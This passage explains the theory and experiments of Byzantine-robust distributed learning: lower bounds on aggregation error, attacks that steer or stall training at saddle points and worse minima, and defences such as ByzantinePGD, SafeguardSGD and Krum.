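The attacker can also choose the direction of the error. Suppose two honest workers have losses that are lowest at −1 and 0, so the best model is −0.5, and the server uses the median. If the attacker imitates a worker whose loss is lowest at 1, training ends at 0. Imitating a worker at −2 makes it end at −1, and imitating one at −0.8 makes it end at −0.8. The attacker can therefore make training end at any point from −1 to 0, but not outside that range.

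With several parameters and a coordinate-wise median, the attacker can make this choice separately for each parameter. If the two honest workers' losses are half the squared distances from (0, 0) and (1, 1), the attacker can make training end at (1, 0), which minimises neither loss.

An error of 0.5 raises the honest loss by 0.125. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that, under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the excess loss falls to at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). For the median of three numbers with one attacker, κ is 1. With honest losses minimized at −1 and 0, G² is 0.25, B is 0 and μ is 1, so the bound is also 0.125. No other rule could guarantee a smaller excess loss in this example.

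### The limits for any algorithm

The same paper extends the argument to n workers, f of them Byzantine. It assumes that the honest objective is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere. An algorithm can then guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

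The first condition sets the *breakdown point*, the fraction of Byzantine workers at which every guarantee fails. It is one half when B is 0 and falls as B grows. When the fraction is below the breakdown point, the second condition sets a minimum error. With 4 of 17 workers Byzantine and μ = 1, this minimum is 0.056G² for B = 0, 0.1G² for B² = 1 and 0.5G² for B² = 2. At B² = 2.25, the limit for a perfect aggregation rule, no algorithm can guarantee a finite error.

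The proof again describes two situations that look identical to the server. It uses workers whose losses differ in steepness as well as in position, and three workers are enough to show how:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\sqrt{K})^2,\qquad \frac{w^2}{2K},\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

Let K be 10,000. The first worker's loss is then lowest at w = 100 and the other two at w = 0, but the second worker's loss is almost flat, so it barely affects the best model. The best model is 99.99 if the first two workers are honest and 0 if the last two are. The server can't tell which of the two steep losses belongs to an honest worker, so in one of the two situations it is wrong by about 50.

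Both honest pairs satisfy the heterogeneity condition with G = ½ and B = 1 for every K. Quadrupling K doubles the possible error, so the error can grow without limit while G and B stay fixed. With B = 1, the breakdown point is one third, which is exactly the share of one attacker among three workers.

Allouah and colleagues looked for this effect by training a simple classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sent sign-reversed gradients. The server combined nearest neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. That breakdown point would correspond to B² = 2, but the cause is uncertain because these rules have larger values of κ than the theoretical minimum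 and may fail before reaching the limit that applies to all algorithms.

### When training minimises a skewed objective

The lower bound for all algorithms depends on f/n, while the guarantees for actual rules depend on κ, which is usually larger. Ruan and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by proving that for any G, B and κ with κB² below 1, there is a κ-robust rule and a convex problem for which the squared gradient remains of order κG²/(1 − κB²), however long training runs.

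A simplified version of their proof has two honest workers with losses ½w² + w and ½w² − w, which are lowest at −1 and 1. Their gradients are w + 1 and w − 1, so the honest average is w and the right solution is 0. The rule is allowed an error of √κ times the spread, which is 1 here, and it always makes this error in the same direction:

$$R=\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}-\sqrt{\kappa}\cdot\frac{g_1-g_2}{2}=w-\sqrt{\kappa}$$

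The model therefore settles at √κ, or at 0.5 if κ is ¼. Rearranging the formula shows that the first worker's gradient has weight (1 − √κ)/2 and the second's has (1 + √κ)/2, so with κ = ¼ the weights are 25 and 75 per cent. Training converges, but it minimises an objective in which the second worker counts three times as much as the first.

In the full proof, the losses for μ = 1 are ½(1 + δ)w² + ew and ½(1 − δ)w² − ew, so they also differ in steepness. The model then settles at √κe/(1 − √κδ), farther from zero than with equal steepness. Momentum doesn't change this, because averaging a constant error over time doesn't reduce it.

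Ruan and colleagues write that the model is "gradually steered away from the true optimizer", but in their proof all workers are honest, and the error comes from an aggregation rule designed to produce it. The theorem therefore shows that κ-robustness alone cannot guarantee a smaller error, but not that an attacker could force the trimmed mean or Krum to err this way in every round.

An attacker can choose the direction of the shift when the aggregate is the median of three workers' gradients. If the two honest workers' losses are lowest at −1 and 0, and the attacker imitates a worker whose loss is lowest at 1, the median equals the gradient of the honest worker at 0 in every round. The honest worker at −1 then has a weight of 0 and the one at 0 has a weight of 1, which are the weights in the formula for κ = 1.

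Wang and colleagues found a similar bias in *centred clipping*, a rule used in practice. The server starts from an estimate of the average, shortens the difference between each worker's vector and this estimate to at most a length τ, and averages the results. This limits the influence of a distant vector, but the vector still contributes a difference of length τ in the direction the attacker chose. These contributions add up if the attackers' vectors all lie in the same direction from the estimate, and cancel if they lie in opposite directions.

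When 4 of 17 workers are Byzantine, the formula Wang and colleagues prove gives a final error of up to 0.67 times the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. The same formula applies to aggregation with the Huber loss, which they show is equivalent. Their own rule removes the influence of distant vectors by leaving them out, but it cannot solve the three-worker example, where the attacker's data look no more unusual than an honest worker's.

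### The gap that remains without an attack

Ruan and colleagues also measured the remaining error in neural networks. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on MNIST, using 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The honest workers had very different data and computed each gradient from a single image, so heterogeneity and noise were high. The attackers relabelled each digit y as 9 − y, reversed the sign of their gradients, or used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts the honest average by a multiple of its standard deviation. Ruan and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a deeper network, batches of four images and somewhat less heterogeneous data. The baseline in both experiments was training with the average of the honest workers alone.

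Momentum improved the robust rules in every setting, but none of them reached the baseline, as the theorem predicts. A gap remained even without an attack, so part of the error comes from the rules' own bias against unusual data.

The experiments are weaker evidence about steering. They measure loss and accuracy, which show how bad the final model is but not whether the attacker chose it. In each round, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* selected its multiplier to push the aggregate as far as possible from the honest average, in whichever direction worked best. It didn't have to keep the same direction from one round to the next. An attacker with a target would accept a smaller push in each round to keep the direction consistent.

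*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed that bias can be severe even without an attacker. The researchers used an uneven version of MNIST in which the first class supplied about half of the images, the second about a quarter, and so on. They shuffled the data and divided them among 16 honest workers, each of which computed gradients from one image at a time. In most rounds, the majority of gradients came from the two most common classes. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum treated the rest as outliers, and accuracy stopped at 75 per cent, the share of those two classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

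### Small biases that add up

All workers in the uneven MNIST experiment drew from the same pool of data, so differences between workers' data are not the only cover for a bias. Noise is enough if the server treats every round as new. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for every *permutation-invariant* algorithm, meaning one whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names separately in each round. Training with the median, the trimmed mean or Krum and no momentum falls into this class. For each such algorithm there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss stays above a constant times

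$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where σ² is the mean squared size of the noise. Two imaginary worlds with 100 workers show how such an error can arise.

- In the first world, 90 honest workers always send w, so the best model is 0. Ten Byzantine workers coordinate so that on average five of them send w − 6 in a round and the others send w.
- In the second world, all workers are honest but noisy. Each sends w − 6 with a probability of 5 per cent and w otherwise. The average is w − 0.3, so the best model is 0.3.

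If the attackers vary how many odd messages they send each round as chance would, the server receives practically the same anonymous messages in both worlds. (In about 1 per cent of rounds, chance would produce more than ten odd messages, which ten attackers cannot imitate. The theorem therefore requires the number of attackers to grow slowly with the number of rounds.) A server that discards the odd messages is right in the first world but wrong by 0.3 in the second, and averaging all the messages reverses these errors. Any compromise is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of the two worlds.

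In the first world, the attack on an averaging server moves the model by only 0.03 in a round that starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Later rounds move it further in the same direction until the slope of the honest loss balances the bias. The flatter the loss, the farther the model moves. A bias of 0.3 in the gradient of ½μw² shifts the solution by 0.3/μ, which is 0.3 for μ = 1 but 30 for μ = 0.01. Karimireddy and colleagues write that such attacks eventually make training diverge, but their theorem proves a weaker result, that the error never disappears for any fixed μ and grows without limit as the loss gets flatter.

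A server that keeps track of which worker sent each message can expose these attackers quickly. After 20 rounds, each Byzantine worker has sent about ten odd messages, while in the second world a typical worker has sent one. With momentum, the server doesn't need a separate record, because a persistent bias survives averaging over rounds.

This defence assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If the attackers can take over different workers in each round, or return under new names, the lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that registering participants in advance would prevent this.

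Memory of past rounds also fails when the attacker's bias resembles ordinary differences between workers' data, because an honest worker with unusual data would have the same record. In the three-worker example, the server would learn nothing new even after a million rounds.

### Shared solutions make exact recovery possible

The three-worker argument depends on honest workers having different best models. If their losses have enough in common, the attacker can no longer disguise its interference as honest disagreement. *2f-redundancy*, a condition that *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits to Gupta and Vaidya, defines how much is enough. It requires every group of at least n − 2f honest workers to have the same best models as all the honest workers together. According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*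 (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021), an algorithm can recover the exact honest solution if and only if the losses satisfy this condition.

With three workers and one attacker, n − 2f is 1, so every honest worker's own loss would have to be lowest at the same model. Losses that are lowest at −1, 0 and 1 don't meet this condition.

Four sensors locating an object on a map can pass this test. Suppose each sensor measures the object's position along a different direction, which narrows the position down to a line. With n = 4 and f = 1, n − 2f is 2, and any two honest sensors determine the position because their lines cross there. If one sensor reports a false line that misses the object, that line crosses the three honest lines at different points. The server can therefore pick the only point where three lines meet, so the attacker has no influence on the result even though the honest sensors have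 different data.

Real measurements are noisy, so three honest lines form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. Liu and colleagues therefore require only that the best models of the different groups lie within a distance ε of one another. The survey reports that this relaxed condition is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to come correspondingly close to the true solution. Redundancy alone isn't enough for every practical algorithm. The method in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020), where workers communicate without a server, also needs further assumptions about the loss functions and a sufficient margin between the honest workers' agreement and the attackers' influence.

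Ruan and colleagues mention one case in which federated learning could satisfy the condition, when models have so many parameters that different honest losses share a minimum. A large network may be able to fit every worker's data at once, and the honest gradients are then all zero at the same model. But no network can fit data that contradict each other. If two people regularly continue the same phrase with different words, a shared model that sees only the phrase can't predict both correctly.

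Giving all workers the same data also provides redundancy. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) do this for volunteers who train a model together on public data. Citing earlier work, they note that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate solution unless workers have the same data. In federated learning, sharing the data would defeat the purpose of keeping it on people's own devices.

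### Heterogeneity can shrink during training

The lower bounds treat G and B as fixed constants. Two papers from 2026 instead use a description of the data to calculate how much honest gradients differ from one another. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies regression, where the model predicts a number from several inputs. Each worker's data follow that worker's own true parameters. For linear regression, the paper shows that B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ now stands for the number of fresh examples each worker uses per round. The condition κB² < 1 no longer restricts the aggregation rule, because workers can satisfy it by using larger batches.

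This relies on the assumption that every worker's inputs are *isotropic*, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. All honest losses are then equally steep, apart from chance differences that disappear as batches grow, which rules out the mix of steep and flat losses that the breakdown example needs. Rescaling the inputs can satisfy the assumption if their statistics are known, but workers also need new examples in every round, and a phone with a few hundred stored photographs doesn't have them.

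The displacement remains even under these assumptions. The final bound still contains κ times the average squared distance between the honest workers' true parameters, and no batch size removes this term. The three-worker example already has B = 0, so larger batches would change nothing there.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues remove this last term by changing the goal. The workers share a *representation*, the part of the model that turns inputs into features. Each worker has its own *head*, a final layer that turns these features into predictions. In each round, a worker first fits its head to its own data and then sends the server a momentum-based update for the representation only. The server aggregates these updates with a κ-robust rule.

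Each worker's gradient for the representation is proportional to its remaining prediction errors. Early in training, these errors are large and differ between workers. As the representation improves, each head can fit its worker's data more closely, so the honest gradients all shrink towards zero and towards one another. This makes malicious gradients harder to disguise as honest ones, and the bound contains no lasting term for differences between workers. In the three-worker example, the method would let each worker keep its own value of −1, 0 or 1, so no shared value would be needed. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern a single model for everyone.

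The guarantee requires κ to be small enough, and it assumes that each worker fits its head exactly and has enough varied data. The most important assumption is that one shared representation, with the right heads, can explain every honest worker's data up to noise. Otherwise, honest workers' gradients will still differ after training, and attackers can use those differences to bias the representation.

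## Can attackers hold training at a saddle point or push it into a worse minimum?

If the loss is convex and not too flat, attackers who cause only a small aggregation error can move the final model only a short way from the honest solution. If the loss has several local minima, an error of the same size can keep training from reaching any of them or change which one it reaches. Yin and colleagues studied how attackers can keep training from reaching a minimum, and called this the saddle point attack.

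### Holding the model near the top

The paper's first example is the two-valley curve F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, where attackers can change the server's aggregate gradient by any amount up to Δ. They can hold the model at a false minimum anywhere between w = −Δ and w = Δ, because the true gradient there is never larger than Δ and they can cancel it.

If training starts at a random point between −r and r, the attackers trap it with probability Δ/r, or with certainty if Δ is larger than r. For any Δ up to ½, the loss at the trapped model is at least 9/64 (about 0.14), while the loss is 0 at the bottom of both valleys. But on the convex loss (w − 1)², the attackers can hold the model at most Δ/2 away from the minimum, where the loss is at most Δ²/4. The table compares the two loss functions for starting points between −1 and 1.

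| Δ | Chance of being trapped near the hilltop | Loss when trapped, at least | Largest lasting loss on the convex curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.141 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.245 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.250 | 0.000025 |

A better aggregation rule makes the model less likely to get trapped, but it does not reduce the damage if the model does get trapped. On the convex curve, a smaller Δ reduces the damage.

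A random start rarely lands that close to a hilltop. Saddle points are more dangerous because gradient descent can lead the model towards them. In Yin and colleagues' second example, the loss near the origin is

$$F(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12 w_1^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2$$

which is a mountain pass with slopes rising along w₁ and falling along w₂. Descent shrinks w₁, which brings the model down to the pass, and enlarges w₂, which takes it away again. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, w₂ grows by 10 per cent per round, so a model that starts with w₂ at only 0.001 passes 1 after 73 rounds.

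The attackers only need to cancel the second part of the gradient, −λw₂, which they can do whenever w₂ lies between −Δ/λ and Δ/λ. The first part still moves the model to the saddle point, where it stops.

Could the server free the model by moving it to a random point nearby? If it picks a point uniformly from a disc of radius r around the pass, and x = Δ/(λr) is below 1, the attackers can still hold the model with probability

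$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin x+x\sqrt{1-x^2}\right)$$

For Δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the chance that the model stays stuck at the saddle point is 61 per cent if the random disturbance has a radius of 0.2, and 13 per cent if the radius is 1. With a radius of 0.1 or less, the model never escapes. Ordinary gradient descent needs only a tiny disturbance to leave a saddle point, but under attack the disturbance has to be larger than the region the attackers control.

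### How workers can produce such an error

In both examples, the attackers choose the aggregation error directly. Real Byzantine workers can only send messages, and the aggregation rule determines how much error those messages cause. Since a κ-robust rule makes no error when all honest workers send the same vector, the attacks work only if noise or differences in the honest workers' data make their vectors differ.

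A small disagreement among the honest workers is enough. Suppose the server uses the median and three honest workers have the losses F(w) − 0.2w, F(w) and F(w) + 0.2w, so the honest objective is their average F(w), the two-valley curve. Their gradients are g − 0.2, g and g + 0.2, where g is the true gradient. Two Byzantine workers can move the median anywhere from g − 0.2 to g + 0.2, so Δ is 0.2.

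The two Byzantine workers can hold the model in place by sending zero in every round. Whenever g lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the honest gradients do not all have the same sign, so the median of the five numbers is zero. The model therefore stays put anywhere between about −0.21 and 0.21. The attackers don't need to know the loss or the other workers' messages, and two workers that sent zero because of a software fault would have the same effect.

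When a model has many parameters, attackers may not be able to cause every error of length Δ under a particular aggregation rule. Yin and colleagues assume they can, so their examples are best read as worst cases.

### Pushing the model over a ridge

The two valleys in Yin and colleagues' curve are equally deep, so the attackers gain nothing by choosing between them. A tilt of 0.1w, which is not in their paper, makes the right-hand valley the worse one:

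$$F(w)=\frac{(w^2-1)^2}{4}+0.1w,\qquad F'(w)=w^3-w+0.1$$

| Point on the curve | w | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better minimum | −1.047 | −0.102 |
| Ridge between the valleys | 0.101 | 0.255 |
| Worse minimum | 0.946 | 0.097 |

Suppose the same five workers take part, with 0.1w added to each honest loss. Training starts at w = 0, where the true gradient g is 0.1, so honest descent goes left and reaches the better minimum. If both Byzantine workers send −1, the median is the lowest honest gradient, g − 0.2. The aggregate at the start is then −0.1, so the model moves right.

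With a learning rate of 0.1, the model reaches 0.114 after eight rounds, which is past the ridge. The attackers can then stop attacking, and honest descent brings the model within 0.01 of the worse minimum about 70 rounds later. It stays there, with a loss 0.2 higher than the honest run would have reached.

The attack works only near the ridge. At w = −0.101 the true gradient is 0.2, which equals the largest error the attackers can introduce. To the left of this point the gradient stays above 0.2 until the model is close to the better minimum, so a run that starts below −0.101 always ends in the better valley. If starting points are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the attack raises the share of runs that end in the worse valley from 47 to 53 per cent.

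Attackers need a larger error to move a model that has already settled in a valley, because they must overcome the steepest part of the slope. They need a Δ above 0.485 to move it from the better valley to the worse one, and above 0.285 to move it back. An attack early in training, before the model settles, can therefore achieve more than a later attack of the same strength.

### ByzantinePGD

Yin and colleagues designed ByzantinePGD, an algorithm that escapes saddle points and false minima. It searches for a *second-order stationary point*, where the gradient is close to zero and the loss does not curve down sharply in any direction. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. On the original two-valley curve, it is −1 at the hilltop and 2 in the valleys, so a curvature test can distinguish the hilltop from the valleys even though the gradient is zero at all three points.

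The algorithm never measures curvature directly. It works as follows:

1. The server runs gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule until the aggregate is no longer than 3Δ.
2. It saves the current model and moves to a random point within a distance r of it.
3. From there it runs robust gradient descent for a limited number of rounds.
4. If the model travels at least a distance R in this time, the server concludes that the saved model was at a saddle point or false minimum, and continues from the new position.
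5. Otherwise it returns to the saved model and tries another random move. After Q failed attempts it outputs the saved model.

On the original two-valley curve, attackers with Δ = 0.2 can hold any model between about −0.21 and 0.21. Suppose they hold it at 0 and the server makes random moves of up to 0.5 in either direction. Each move has a 58 per cent chance of landing outside that range, so the chance that five in a row fail is about 1 per cent. Once outside, the model moves downhill until the gradient again drops to 0.2, at w = 0.88 or −0.88. The attackers can stop it there, but the loss at that point is only 0.013.

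The server judges whether the model has escaped a saddle point by how far it moves, so it doesn't need workers to report loss values, which Byzantine workers could falsify. Attackers also can't fake an escape at a good minimum, because they can lengthen each step only slightly, and Yin and colleagues prove that a model that travels a distance R in so few rounds must have reached a lower loss.

Their proof that random moves work compares two models that start at different points along the direction in which the loss curves down. Descent drives the two apart, and the attackers can reduce the gap by only a fixed amount per round. In the mountain-pass example with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a gap v grows by 0.1v per round, and attackers with Δ = 0.1 can shrink it by at most 0.02. Any gap above 0.2 therefore keeps growing, so the attackers cannot trap both models. This means the starting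 points from which they can trap a model lie in a strip no wider than 0.2, and a large enough random move will probably land outside it.

A model with many parameters makes this harder. In d dimensions, a random move of length r has a component of only about r/√d along any one direction. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, a move of length 1 shifts the model by less than 0.001 along the direction that leads out of the trap. The server must make longer moves, but if they are too long, the model ends up where the loss has a different shape. Balancing these requirements leads to the guarantee that, with high probability, the final model satisfies

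$$\|\nabla F\|\le 4\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{curvature}\;\ge\;-C\,\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\log(10/\Delta)$$

in every direction, where C depends on how quickly the gradient and the curvature can change. The number of rounds grows roughly as 1/Δ². The server has to know Δ in advance, since it sets the stopping threshold and the length of the random moves.

### How close this comes to the limit

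Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better if its only information is a gradient with an error of up to Δ. They use a family of rippled losses:

$$f_s(w)=\Delta^{3/2}\sin\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{\Delta}}+s\right)$$

Each loss function has a slope of at most Δ everywhere, so the attackers can make every aggregate zero. The server then gets no information about s, which sets the position of the ripples, and for some s its final model lies near a crest. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a curvature above −½√Δ. ByzantinePGD matches the gradient limit up to a constant factor. Its curvature guarantee is of order Δ^(2/5), while the limit is of order Δ^(1/2), and Yin and colleagues write that they do not know which is right.

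These ripples are shallow. For Δ = 0.01, the loss at a crest is only 0.002 higher than at a trough, so the attackers have complete control over where training goes but can barely change the loss. They could do more damage on a long, gentle slope, where a gradient below Δ can still add up to a large difference in loss.

The constants seriously limit the theorem's practical use. C is 1,900 times a sum that equals 2 if the gradient and the curvature each change at a rate of at most 1. This limit on the gradient already implies that curvature is never below −1, so the theorem adds something only if its bound is above −1. With a single parameter, this requires a Δ below about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Yin and colleagues state that they did not try to optimise the constants, and the result is useful mainly for describing how the error scales.

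Even with perfect constants, the guarantee would still depend on d. For the classifier with d = 1,663,370 parameters, Δ would have to be below 1/√d, or about 0.0008. The paper's best rule for large models repeatedly removes outliers. Its proven error is small enough only if the workers together have more than about d² training examples, or 2.8 trillion here. For this reason, Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, call the curvature guarantee uninformative for many problems.

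### Measuring curvature

The server could instead ask for information about curvature. In the method of Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method with Communication Efficiency*, each worker computes its gradient g and its Hessian H, the table of all second derivatives, and sends the step s that minimises

$$g^{\top}s+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,s^{\top}Hs+\frac{M}{6}\gamma^2\|s\|^3$$

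where γ is now a weight on the curvature terms and M limits the length of the step. The server discards the longest steps and averages the rest.

On the original two-valley curve at w = 0.1, the gradient is −0.099 and the curvature is −0.97. With γ = 1 and M = 6, an honest worker sends a step of 0.40 to the right. The negative curvature lengthens the step, so the attackers have to cancel one about four times as long as the gradient. Ghosh and colleagues report that ByzantinePGD needed 25 per cent more iterations than their method in experiments on regression problems, which are much simpler than neural networks. Discarding long steps also does not remove a malicious step of ordinary length in the wrong direction.

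Li and colleagues estimate the gradient and the Hessian robustly, and prove error bounds that don't grow with the number of parameters. In their setting, an attacker corrupts a fraction of the training examples instead of controlling workers. Their method needs a number of examples proportional to d², and they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid this. The Hessian of the classifier above has about 2.8 trillion entries, so federated workers could not send it.

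### SafeguardSGD

Holding a model at a false minimum requires a persistent bias, and a server with a memory can look for one. SafeguardSGD, the algorithm of Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, builds on this idea:

1. For each worker, the server keeps two running sums of the gradients it has sent, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window.
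2. For each window, it finds a worker whose sum lies close to the sums of more than half of all workers, and uses this sum as a reference.
3. It expels every worker whose sum is too far from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers, adds a little random noise and updates the model.

If the noise in an honest worker's updates has size 1 in each round, the noise in their sum over 10,000 rounds is about 100, while a constant bias of 0.5 adds 5,000. To stay hidden over T rounds, attackers must keep their average bias below roughly 1/√T, so summing over more rounds limits them to a smaller average bias.

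The theorem covers any Byzantine minority. It guarantees that in at least a constant fraction of the rounds, the gradient is no longer than ε and the curvature is at least −√ε, for any ε the operator chooses, provided that the number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{d\,\big(F(w_0)-F^*\big)}{\varepsilon^4}\left(\frac{f^2}{n^2}+\frac1n\right)$$

There is no error floor, whereas Δ limits how accurate ByzantinePGD can be. The attackers can only make training take longer, so at a saddle point the attack would only stall it. With 100 workers, the expression in brackets is 0.01 without Byzantine workers, 0.02 with 10 and 0.17 with 40, so by this bound 40 attackers can slow training about seventeenfold.

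This result assumes that the honest workers share one objective, so each honest worker's gradient equals the true gradient plus bounded noise that averages out. The three honest workers with gradients g − 0.2, g and g + 0.2 break this assumption. The server would have to expel honest workers or tolerate a lasting bias of 0.2, which is enough for the attackers to hold the model on the hilltop.

A short push over a ridge is also difficult to detect. Suppose 4 of 10 workers want to shift the average gradient by 0.2 for eight rounds, as in the example with unequal valleys. Each must add a bias of 0.5 per round, or 4 in total, while the noise in an honest worker's sum over those rounds is about 2.8. A lower learning rate gives the server more rounds in which to detect the push. At 0.001 instead of 0.1, the push would take about 700 rounds, and each attacker's bias would add up to 350, compared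 with noise of about 26.

### What the experiments tested

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Training with the honest workers alone reached 91.7 per cent. The variance attack comes from *A Little Is Enough*, with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. In other attacks, the Byzantine workers reversed their gradients, trained on wrong labels or sent gradients that were 1,000 rounds old. In the last two rows, the researchers shortened the reversed gradients to 0.6 or 0.7 of their length to stay near the limit of what SafeguardSGD tolerates. Krum faced only 3 attackers because it can't withstand 4 of 10.

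| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum (3 attackers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance attack | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Wrong labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Old gradients | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
| Reversed, length 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| Reversed, length 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 |

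SafeguardSGD's memory clearly helped against the variance attack. After 100 rounds, the gradient sums of two honest workers were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while those of an honest worker and a Byzantine one were at least 12.5 apart. The server had expelled all attackers by round 150. It expelled nobody who used wrong labels or old gradients, but these attacks did no harm even with the attackers' gradients included in the average.

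In the most successful attack on SafeguardSGD, the attackers reversed their gradients and scaled them to 0.6 of their original length, just short enough to avoid expulsion. This lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8, from 68 to 60 per cent, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When they scaled the gradients to 0.7 instead, the server caught some of the attackers and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered.

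The comparison probably understates how well the older rules can perform. Each worker used only 10 images per gradient and no momentum, so the gradients were noisy. The coordinate-wise median reached only 31.9 per cent accuracy against the wrong-label attack, which barely affected SafeguardSGD. Against reversed gradients, plain averaging reached 81.4 per cent and beat all three older rules in the table.

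These experiments don't show whether SafeguardSGD escapes a saddle point attack, because none of the attackers tried to hold the model at a saddle point. The researchers also left out the random noise that the theorem requires and relied on the noise of ordinary training instead.

Another test is closer to the eight-round push. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attacked an older algorithm, designed for convex losses, that adds up each worker's gradients over the whole run instead of over windows. Four of ten workers behaved honestly except during five passes through the data, when they multiplied their gradients by −5. Their total deviation stayed within the range of an honest worker's, so the server didn't expel them. When the attack came late in training, accuracy fell to 11 per cent within two passes and never recovered above 40 per cent. The temporary attack did lasting damage to a real network,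 but the learning rate had by then dropped to a hundredth of its initial value, so the network may have been in a worse minimum or may have been recovering too slowly.

### A genuine minimum passes every test

At the worse minimum of the curve with unequal valleys, the gradient is zero and the curvature is 1.68. This makes it a second-order stationary point of the honest objective, so ByzantinePGD and SafeguardSGD both meet their guarantees if they end there. Random moves don't reliably avoid the worse valley either. From w = 0, a move of up to 0.5 in either direction lands to the right of the ridge, in the worse valley, 40 per cent of the time. Attackers with Δ = 0.2 can also push models that land between −0.101 and the ridge into that valley, which raises the share that ends there to 60 per cent. For ByzantinePGD, an escape into either valley counts as a success.

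Newer theorems do not close this gap. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts a recent training method that reshapes the momentum before each step. It proves faster convergence under an extra assumption about how smoothly curvature changes, but it still bounds only the size of the gradient and leaves the error floor caused by Byzantine workers unchanged. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (2025) proves that random noise helps distributed training find a second-order stationary point with high probability, but it assumes that workers follow the protocol.

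For some problems, avoiding saddle points is enough because every local minimum is also a global one, so attackers have no worse minimum to push training into. Ghosh and colleagues list several, including some neural networks and matrix completion, where a model fills in the missing entries of a table. However, Li and colleagues point out that this property is fragile, because in matrix completion an adversary can create bad second-order stationary points just by revealing additional correct entries. If the server treats Byzantine workers' data as honest, those workers may be able to change the loss landscape without sending anything false.

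Ghosh and colleagues also cite an argument that in larger neural networks, local minima are about as good as global ones. If that is true, attackers gain little by pushing a network from one minimum to another, but they could still leave it in a flat region where it has learned nothing useful.

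## Can training converge as promised and still end at a useless model?

A year after the first convergence theorem for Krum, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that "convergence is not enough". Two of them had helped design Krum, and they did not dispute its proof. They claimed that attackers can let training converge and still make it end in a region where the model is useless. Their argument starts from the fact that Krum and similar robust rules compare updates by the distance between whole vectors, which reveals little about any single parameter when there are many.

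### How one large error hides among many small ones

Suppose a model has d parameters and two honest gradients differ by 1 in the entry for each parameter. The squared differences add up to d, so the gradients are √d apart, which is about 283 for d = 80,000 and 1,000 for d = 1,000,000. An attacker can copy one of these gradients and add √d to a single entry. The resulting vector is exactly as far from the copied gradient as the other honest gradient is. A rule that only measures distance therefore cannot distinguish a small difference in every entry from a huge difference in one.

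In the attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues built on this, all Byzantine workers send the same vector:

$$B=\bar g+\gamma\, e_j$$

Here ḡ is the average of the honest gradients, e_j is 1 for parameter j and 0 for all others, and γ is the size of the spike. The attackers choose the largest γ at which the server still selects B. Since all workers here draw from the same data, the attackers can estimate ḡ themselves.

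Krum's scoring shows how large the spike can be. Suppose the noise in an honest gradient has standard deviation s in every parameter. Two honest gradients are then about √(2d)·s apart, but each is only about √d·s from the average. This gap leaves a single attacker room for a spike of √d·s, or 283s for d = 80,000. Several attackers have more room because their identical vectors count as one another's nearest neighbours. With 27 attackers among 57 workers, Krum scores each vector by its 28 nearest neighbours. For B, 26 of these are copies at distance zero, so B wins as long as

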